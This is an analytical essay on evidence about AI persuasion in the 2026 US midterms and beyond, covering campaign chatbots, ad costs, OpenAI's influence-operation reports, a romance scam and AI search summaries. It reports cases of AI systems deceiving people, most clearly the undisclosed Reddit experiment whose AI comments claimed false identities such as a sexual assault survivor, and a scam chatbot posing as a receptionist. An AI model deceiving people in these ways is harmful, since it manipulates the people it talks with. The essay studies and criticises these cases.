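The reply rate limits how many votes the chatbot could have gained for Parsi, however persuasive it was. If it had won over everyone it talked to, he would have gained 400 votes, while a 10-percentage-point increase in his support among them would mean a gain of 40.

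Even that may be too generous, because these chatbots are often used more to learn voters' views than to change them. CBS News says they do try to change voters' minds in some cases. Another vendor's system, Convos, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi personally phoned voters whom the chatbot had rated as strongly opposed to him. A chatbot conversation could therefore win a vote indirectly by prompting a phone call, which a persuasion experiment would not include.

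Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply to the chatbot stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Tadepalli treats this as a sign of weak engagement and attributes the figure to the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, although it is Vector's. An hour would be several times longer than a typical laboratory conversation. But the figure comes from a company with a product to sell, and an hour of texting can include long gaps between messages.

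None of these figures comes from a comparison with a control group, so they cannot show whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. A campaign could find out with a randomised trial, but the obvious design is impractical. The campaign would have to survey about 122,000 people in each group to detect an average effect of 0.17 points among everyone it texted, assuming answers vary as much as in the earlier calculations.

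A better trial would randomly assign people after they reply, either to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or to one that only asks what they care about. If 400 people replied and half of each group answered a survey afterwards, the trial could detect a difference of about 6 points. It would test Tadepalli's explanation directly, because nobody would have paid these people to talk.

### The price of attention

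Campaigns can also buy attention. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2025 with two small advertising campaigns on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Both ads invited people to talk to a chatbot, and one offered them a dollar for doing so. The researchers compared the cost with that of hiring people through Prolific, a survey platform:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
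|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that every 100 conversations produce five lasting changes of mind, based on the effect that remained at the survey experiment's follow-up. According to Simon, the published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75. The $100 comparison figure for a video ad is based on the very pessimistic assumption described earlier.

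Chen and colleagues also counted an exchange as a conversation if the person wrote even one message. Of the 102 people who wrote through the paid ad, only 73 sent a second message. Counting only those people raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. The typical participant in the survey experiments wrote four messages, so even a two-message conversation would probably have less effect than the calculation assumes.

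The paid ad reached 8,253 people, so fewer than 1% of those who saw it wrote two messages. Texting produced conversations at a similar rate. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the prices they paid, this would cost roughly $4 million, a small sum for a national campaign. The number of people willing to talk therefore limits the method more than its cost does.

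The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 had about one and a half times the effect of a video on immigration. If that advantage lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, but the ad would still have to persuade people to start a conversation.

### AI-made ads and the election result

Campaigns and outside groups spent far more on AI-generated ads than on conversational AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that spending on these ads in the midterms was at least $187 million, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Over 90% of the money supported Republicans.

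Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put spending on the ads at just under $80 million in early September. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers find the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring, and may miss some. By October the count had passed $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). Some of the increase was new spending, and some may have come from older ads that were found later.

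These ads provide little evidence of how well a chatbot persuades. A viewer cannot raise an objection to an ad, and an ad has room for only a few facts, so it lacks the features that seem to make AI conversations persuasive. The AI mostly supplies the pictures. The project's examples in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) include a fake Anthony Fauci running around a state fair with a huge syringe, and ads with computer-generated crowds. To find out what the AI added, a researcher would have to compare such an ad with a conventionally filmed version of the same message.

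Political strategists told NHPR that the ads had not swayed voters. One of them, Basil Smikle, thought that many were too absurd and that true stories told by real people work better. He may be right, but nobody measured the ads' effect, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that experts are overconfident when they judge how persuasive a message is.

Tadepalli argues more systematically that if AI messages were changing minds, the side that used them most should have gained support late in the campaign, and the polls should have missed some of that gain. Republicans did most of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

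This result makes a very large effect seem unlikely, but a modest one could easily be hidden in it. Suppose AI ads gained Republicans half a point, while errors in predicting who would vote led the polls to underestimate Democrats by 4.5 points. Democrats would still have outperformed the polls by four points. The polls would also already include anyone the ads had persuaded in September. Campaigns also do not choose their methods at random. If losing candidates took more risks with AI, their results would make the ads look less effective than they were.

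The result is an even weaker test of persuasion through conversation, because only some campaigns used chatbots and most people they texted never replied. Even if the chatbots had been as persuasive as in the laboratory, an effect of 0.17 points per targeted voter would have been too small to detect in the results.

### How far covert operations reach

Tadepalli's other main evidence is OpenAI's series of reports on covert influence operations, in which people use ChatGPT to spread propaganda while hiding who they are. He cites the first, from 2024, which covered five operations. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest) and measures how far an operation's material has spread.

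More recent operations have done better. OpenAI uses the scale to separate material that stays on one platform from material that spreads to real audiences, news outlets or politicians:

| Grade | What OpenAI observed | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts on one platform, with no sign of wider spread | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 3 (lower end) | Posts on several platforms, with some signs of reaching real audiences | Promotion of the International Burke Institute |
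| 4 (lower end) | Articles on Argentine or African news sites, but little success on social media | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" |
| 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Public comment by politicians | "Dark Clark" |

The lowest grade went to a group of accounts that OpenAI thought might be connected to an influence effort from China. The Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts in Israel, but the people promoting it with ChatGPT were very likely in Russia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation, invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to real editors. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports its grade.

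OpenAI disclosed Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America, in October 2026. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says it was the first operation to receive a 5 since the reports began. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one of its schemes. The Russians said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish news outlet covered one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

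This happened before Tadepalli wrote, and it contradicts his view that such operations are hopelessly ineffective. But it is not evidence that language models are persuasive. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work. The story spread because schools, journalists and a politician passed it on.

An accidental comparison in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) supports Simon's point about attention. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and their wording differed, but audience size is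 by far the most likely explanation for the gap.

The Breakout Scale grades how far a message spreads, so even a high grade does not show that anyone changed their mind. A newspaper can publish an article that persuades none of its readers. The scale would also miss the kind of persuasion that experiments measure. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people in private messages might leave no public trace, and would get a low grade.

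Investigators can also misjudge how far an operation has spread. OpenAI first put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. Operators also have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress their bosses or clients. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says that internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' success.

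OpenAI could also be missing operations that worked. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described wider efforts involving hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers.

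The low grades of the operations that OpenAI catches are therefore weak evidence about the ones it misses, which could be more skilful or simply too small for anyone to notice. These reports also contain no evidence that covert AI persuasion is working on a large scale, so anyone who claims that it is needs evidence from elsewhere.

### When a few victims are enough

Scammers use conversation more directly than propagandists do. The February 2026 report describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that used OpenAI's models to run a romance scam. The group bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in things like golf and yachts. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, scammers used ChatGPT and automated replies to win the men's trust, then pressed them for larger and larger payments.

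OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' records suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. The records cannot show how many people would have paid without the AI. Human scammers ran similar schemes long before chatbots existed, and OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were an important reason this one found victims.

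The scam is not a counterexample to Tadepalli's argument, which covers only political and social media persuasion, but it shows why low engagement is less of an obstacle to some kinds of misuse. If an ad reaches a million people and 100 of them hand over $1,000 each, the scammer makes $100,000, while a politician who persuaded 100 people would gain only 100 votes. The average effect per targeted person is the right measure for an election, but it would make this scam look harmless.

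### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Users award a "delta" to comments that succeed, even partly. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments there without telling the users. In a draft of their results, they reported that these comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did.

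The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. In some comments, the AI also claimed false identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After users reacted strongly, the researchers decided not to publish it formally.

The secrecy removed some of the usual problems with persuasion experiments. Nobody was paid to read the comments, and the users had no reason to please a researcher. This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with some critics' view that AI persuasion works only on survey platforms.

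But the comparison with humans is weak. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, not to AI or human replies. Many human comments on Reddit are hasty or arrive after the discussion has moved on, so an AI that writes a careful answer to every post could beat the average without beating a person who made the same effort. The AI also used false identities, so a reader may have given a delta for the supposed personal experience instead of the argument.

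A delta is also a poor substitute for a before-and-after rating, because it shows that a user publicly acknowledged some change of view, but not how large the change was or whether it lasted. If the researchers had asked for consent, they could have surveyed the same users before the conversation and again a few months later.

The result fits Simon's view, since people who were already paying attention seem to have responded to the arguments. Tadepalli could reply that a forum for people who want their views challenged is also an easy setting for persuasion. To decide between them, researchers would need to test people who are paying attention but did not come to have their views challenged.

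### People who ask a chatbot themselves

People who use an AI assistant to look something up are such an audience. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by The Standard, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information, but people can still learn from a source they don't consider the most credible.

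Young people see these summaries especially often. Pew Research found that 79% of Americans under 30 see them at least occasionally, according to *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, a Campaigns & Elections column for campaign professionals.

A small effect on this audience could matter more than a large one on people who reply to campaign texts:

| Audience | Share of voters | Assumed effect (points) | Average over all voters (points) |
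|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a campaign's chatbot | 1.7% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Uses AI to look into a race | 20% | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Sees election details in an AI summary | 40% | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The first row generously assumes that the campaign texts every voter. The other two rows assume that people act as they said they would in the survey, and that the AI's answers consistently favour the same candidate. If the answers help one candidate with some voters and the opponent with others, the effects largely cancel out.

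Campaigns have noticed this audience. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks what language models say about candidates and suggests ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite. The column in Campaigns & Elections gives an example from the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. When asked what the Republican Jack Ciattarelli would do about healthcare, Google's AI cited none of his own pages but did cite a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed his opponent.

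This can happen without anyone instructing Google's model to persuade people. A group can influence the answer by publishing pages that the model can easily use, and the reader sees what looks like a neutral summary. However, the example does not show that any voter changed their mind, and its author wants campaigns to take AI search seriously.

Surveys are a rough guide to how people use AI, because people forget what they asked or don't notice that a summary was AI-generated. Usage logs, in which a company records what people typed and what its assistant answered, are better for counting. They can show how many users asked about a candidate, how long they stayed, and whether the answers favored one side.

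Logs are much less useful for showing how the answers affected people. They contain no rating of users' views from before the conversation, and they can't show what the same users would have believed without it. Suppose users who ask an assistant about a candidate later ask how to volunteer for her campaign. The assistant may have persuaded them, or they may have asked about her because they already liked her. Users who disliked the answers might also have switched to another assistant, in which case their later conversations would be missing from the logs.

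Reading the transcript of a conversation can mislead someone about which way the chatbot moved people. In the flattery experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot gave people more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet moved them away from that leaning.

A company that releases updates in stages could easily run the trial suggested earlier, which randomly assigns people to two versions of an assistant. But the trial would not measure the effect of using an assistant compared with not using one, because both groups would have one. To measure that, researchers would have to recruit people who do not yet use an assistant and randomly give some of them access.
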